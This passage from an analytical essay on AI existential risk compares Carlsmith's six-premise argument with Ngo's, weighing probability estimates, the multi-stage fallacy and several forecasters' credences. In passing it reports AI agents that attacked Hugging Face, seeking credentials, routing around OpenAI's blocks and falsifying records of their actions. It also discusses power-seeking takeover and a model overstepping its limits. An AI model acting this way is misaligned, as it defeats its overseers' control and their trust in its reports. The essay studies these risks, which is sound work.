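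But even the point on which they seem to agree depends on which row C4 is in. C4 covers deployment, which Ngo discusses under N4. If C4 moves to the last row, N3 corresponds to C3 alone, at 0.40, and N4 corresponds to C4, C5 and C6, at about 0.25. Carlsmith then appears more confident in N3 than in N4, although none of his credences has changed.

In the first row, C1 has a deadline and N1 doesn't, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2090 can accept N1 and reject C1. N1 also requires much more capable systems than C1 does. The deadline makes C1 harder to satisfy than N1, while the lower capability requirement makes it easier, so Carlsmith's 65% is neither a maximum nor a minimum for N1. C2 is about incentives, so the 0.52 is the probability that people will be able to build APS systems and have strong reasons to, not that they will build them.

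N2 is the hardest to translate, because Carlsmith gives no separate number for large-scale goals. He doubts C3 partly because an AI will only deceive its testers if it cares about what happens after deployment, and he doubts C4 partly because short time horizons might limit the damage. A reader might agree with all of his credences but think there is only a 50% chance that AIs will have large-scale goals. Halving his total would count some of the same doubt twice, but leaving it unchanged assumes that Carlsmith allowed for exactly as much doubt as the reader has.

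The 5% isn't a limit on the probability of Ngo's argument either. Carlsmith's premises could all come true through many expert hacking systems, without any superintelligence. Ngo's could all come true in 2090, or in a world where alignment was easy but companies skipped it.

### Whether C1 is already true

Anyone who grants C1 can divide Carlsmith's total by 0.65, which gives about 8%. Granting C2 as well gives about 10%.

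The AI systems of 2026 come close to meeting C1, and arguably meet it. Hacking is one of the tasks Carlsmith lists as conferring power. OpenAI's "critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities implies that the model can do an expert's work. But it doesn't imply that the model outperforms the best human hackers, as C1 requires. Whether it does depends largely on whether "outperform" covers speed and the ability to run many copies, or only skill.

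Agentic planning is easier to establish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July wrote down plans, shared what they learned and changed their approach when OpenAI blocked a route. They also showed some strategic awareness, because they sought credentials and internet access for what these would let them do, and some falsified records of their own actions. But their plans were about a test and the computers around it, so it is less clear that they had a good model of what power over people would get them, or would use one in planning.

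Someone who reads C1 generously can therefore say that it is already true, while a stricter reader can say that it is nearly true. The difference matters less because C1 has until 2070. Someone who thinks C1 is nearly true with 44 years to go should give it much more than 65%, unless they expect a very long ban or a disaster that halts progress.

They shouldn't stop at dividing by 0.65, however. That would be correct if all they had learned was that APS systems will be feasible at some point before 2070. They have also learned that this is happening early. Carlsmith's 40% for C3 is in effect an average over many possible dates, and he remarks that 50 years is a long time for researchers to learn to control the objectives of AI systems. Suppose he had thought there was a one in four chance that C1, if true, would come true before 2035, and that C3 would then have a probability of 0.55, compared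 with 0.35 for later dates. The average is

0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.40.

When C1 comes true early, the probability of C3 should be 0.55, which raises the total from 8% to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but Soares also expects the effect. He told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

The earlier APS systems become feasible, the more time they also have to disempower humanity before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. They would have more than forty years if they became feasible in 2026, but only five if they became feasible in 2065. C4 and C5 should both go up for that reason alone.

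Carlsmith doubted C2 mainly because planning might turn out not to be very useful. That doubt looks weaker now that companies are working hard to make their models finish long tasks. The evidence on C3 is mixed. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to overstep its limits suggests that well-behaved systems are harder to build, but OpenAI caught the problem in testing. Carlsmith had expected ordinary testing to reveal many such problems, and the more it reveals, the fewer unsafe systems will look attractive to deploy.

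Readers may also picture the wrong systems when judging C5. If C1 is true in 2026, it is because of systems that barely pass the threshold. A reader who imagined something far more powerful needs to estimate how likely APS systems are to become that powerful by 2070, and C1 no longer helps with that estimate.

### Whether six steps make the total too low

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares objects that the number of premises may largely determine the final estimate. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each premise a probability near 50%, so the combined probability of *n* premises comes out around 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three premises and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two numbers, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects this habit.

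He calls the mistake the multi-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and badly underestimated his chances of winning it.

There is nothing wrong with multiplying conditional probabilities if they are correct. The difficulty is in imagining how much one would have learned by the time several premises had come true. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures: a company deploys an unsafe system, regulators ignore the first accidents, and governments fail to contain the last one. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that institutions are generally incompetent. If they are, each failure has a probability of 0.9. If they aren't, each has a probability of 0.2. In advance, every failure looks 55% likely, and someone who multiplies 0.55 by itself three times gets about 17%. The correct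 answer is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.37.

The first failure is evidence of incompetence, so it makes the second more likely, and the two together make the third more likely still. The conditional probabilities should rise from 0.55 to 0.77 to 0.87.

Soares' estimates are far higher than Carlsmith's. He gave the premises in a three-premise version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then got 69% on the six-premise version. He took the drop as a sign that he makes the mistake too, and said his real estimate was higher than either figure.

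The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report, thought its framing lowers people's estimates in another way. The report focuses on how a catastrophe might happen, which leads readers to consider whether some particular AI system will disempower humanity. Lifland would rather ask how people could reach a situation in which nobody will ever deploy such a system. He compares this to board games, where players look for a position from which they can expect to win. If that situation is hard to reach because so many companies and governments can build AI, some premises deserve probabilities so high that they feel overconfident. Lifland's own credences were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%.

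Carlsmith agreed with Lifland that it is important to reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems. But he thought asking how humanity could reach a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

He also accepted part of Soares' objection. He named general incompetence and a fast take-off as possible common causes, and said he had been thinking about raising C5, since a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage may be more likely to lose control altogether than he had assumed. But he saw little connection between, say, how hard alignment is and when advanced AI arrives. He added that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should consider each part separately. In the discussion of *Draft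 report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that people who don't break a claim into parts can overlook how much it requires.

Soares agreed that some arguments are like this, but thought that survival requires a lot to go right. He imagined someone who believes humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research community is competent. If they give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, they get a 22.5% chance of survival. So a cautious forecaster could arrive at a risk of 1.6% or 77.5%, depending on whether they divide catastrophe or survival into steps. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold, for instance if an only moderately competent community faced an easy problem.

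That is a fair reply to the example, and it also applies to Carlsmith's argument, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. An AI system might escape before anyone decides to deploy it. Somebody might build one out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that doesn't quite count as an APS system might seek power. The product of the six credences is therefore a lower bound on Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for the missing scenarios. In his exchange with Soares, he doubted that they make up close to half of the risk. If they did, the total would be about 10%.

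This correction doesn't address Soares' main worry. Someone can list every route to catastrophe and still give each step on the main route too low a probability. Also, 5% is a lower bound only for someone who accepts the six credences, which may be too high.

More recently, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* raises the same objection against a very optimistic writer who divides the argument into five stages. The objection alone can't show that an estimate is too low. A forecaster who suspects that theirs is can estimate the chance of catastrophe directly, compare it with the product of the premises' probabilities, and look for the premise that explains the gap.

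### Shorter versions of the argument

Carlsmith took a first step against the problem in his appendix, where he restates the argument in three premises.

| Shorter version | Credence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems will be feasible | 65% | Same as C1 |
| Safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | Same as C3, but no longer assumes C2 |
| Deployed misaligned systems will disempower humans on a catastrophic scale | 20% | Merges C4, C5 and C6 |

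The middle figure is lower than his 40% for C3 because unsafe systems are less likely to look attractive if nobody has a strong incentive to build APS systems.

The three credences multiply to 4.6%, slightly less than the original 5.1%. The probability should not have gone down, because every catastrophe that fits the six premises also fits these three, as do some in which incentives were weak. The difference is trivial for estimates this rough, but it shows how hard they are to keep consistent.

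If Carlsmith had simply been moving his estimate for every premise towards 50%, halving the number of premises should have raised his total to around 12.5%. It stayed near 5%, but this is only weak evidence that he wasn't doing so, because he already had the longer version in mind and was trying to make the two agree.

The appendix also restates both versions in negative form, giving the probability that each premise is false and a 95% probability that humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe. Soares didn't think this helped, because a single false premise is enough for humanity to be safe, so adding premises makes safety look more likely. Carlsmith answered that he had meant to address a different bias, people's tendency to feel virtuous when they give a low probability to any claim.

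The shorter version of Carlsmith's argument isn't much closer to Ngo's. Its last premise resembles N4, but it still doesn't mention large-scale goals. Hadshar's version comes closer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument in four parts: a set of preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. In an appendix, Hadshar compares Carlsmith's premises with these claims and notes that they are closely related but not identical.

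| Carlsmith | Hadshar | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Preconditions | AI systems will have the relevant abilities "in the not-too-distant future", not just be feasible by 2070 |
| C2 | None | Dropped |
| C3 | Misalignment | Some capable systems will develop misaligned goals |
| C4 | Power-seeking | No mention of deployment or of $1 trillion in damage |
| C5 and C6 | Existential consequences | Merged into one step |

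The changes to C1 and C3 bring the argument closer to Ngo's. Like Ngo, Hadshar describes systems that will exist. Hadshar's systems also pursue goals consistently over long periods, which restores part of what N2 requires, though a goal can last a long time and still be small. The misalignment premise is now about the goals AI systems will have, so it matches N3 much better than C3 does. However, Hadshar replaces strategic awareness with situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and can tell whether it is in training or deployed. A system could know both without understanding how power would help it.

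Carlsmith's credences don't carry over to this version. His 40% for C3 would be too low for Hadshar's misalignment premise if safe systems are easy to build but some developers don't bother. His 65% for C4 may be too low for the power-seeking premise, since an AI that steals a thousand dollars would satisfy it. The last step then has to get from a small theft to the end of human control, so its probability should be lower than the 38% he gives C5 and C6 together.

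Hadshar reviewed the evidence without giving probabilities and found it concerning but inconclusive. Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, and good conceptual arguments for misaligned power-seeking but no public examples of it in real systems. The break-in at Hugging Face is arguably now such an example, but it provides little evidence about whether power-seeking would reach an existential scale.

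### Other people's estimates

Several people have assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% before looking at Carlsmith's credences, and later thought 4% was more accurate because he had underestimated C4. He was slightly more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies.

Others disagreed far more. Open Philanthropy collected reviews from researchers including Ben Garfinkel, the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. It later paid the company Good Judgment to run a similar exercise with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The superforecasters' figures below are the medians from May 2023.

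| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 | C6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
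| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Some of these totals aren't the products of the rows. Kokotajlo's credences multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, and he shared Soares' worry about arguments with many steps. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their stated total. The same bias may explain this gap, but it could also come from combining different people's answers, because the median of everyone's totals needn't equal the product of the medians.

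People with similar totals can have quite different reasons. Garfinkel and the superforecasters are both at or below 1%. Garfinkel doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and that C3 is true. The superforecasters accept C1 to C3 more readily than Carlsmith does, but expect humans to stay in control anyway. They put the probability that all three premises are true at 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. Given those premises, Carlsmith puts the chance of catastrophe at about 25%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. Most of that difference comes from C5. The superforecasters think there is about a 10% chance that misaligned AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 14%, but they expect people to recover from it.

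The superforecasters' largest doubt corresponds to N4, the premise Ngo was most confident in after N1. But their answers don't show that they would reject N4. They were judging whether APS systems could take over after a trillion dollars of damage, and they might have given a higher probability for superintelligent AIs with large-scale goals.

Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer to their 40% for C6, because he sees that premise as largely a question of philosophy and ethics rather than forecasting. Replacing the 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

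He lowered his own estimate only slightly in response. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions that reach decades ahead, where nobody has yet been able to check their record. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people would think the risk lower than he did. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. That question is closer to Ngo's than the six premises are, because it covers a longer period and assumes that AGI arrives. The superforecasters' estimate for it was six times as high as their estimate for the six premises.
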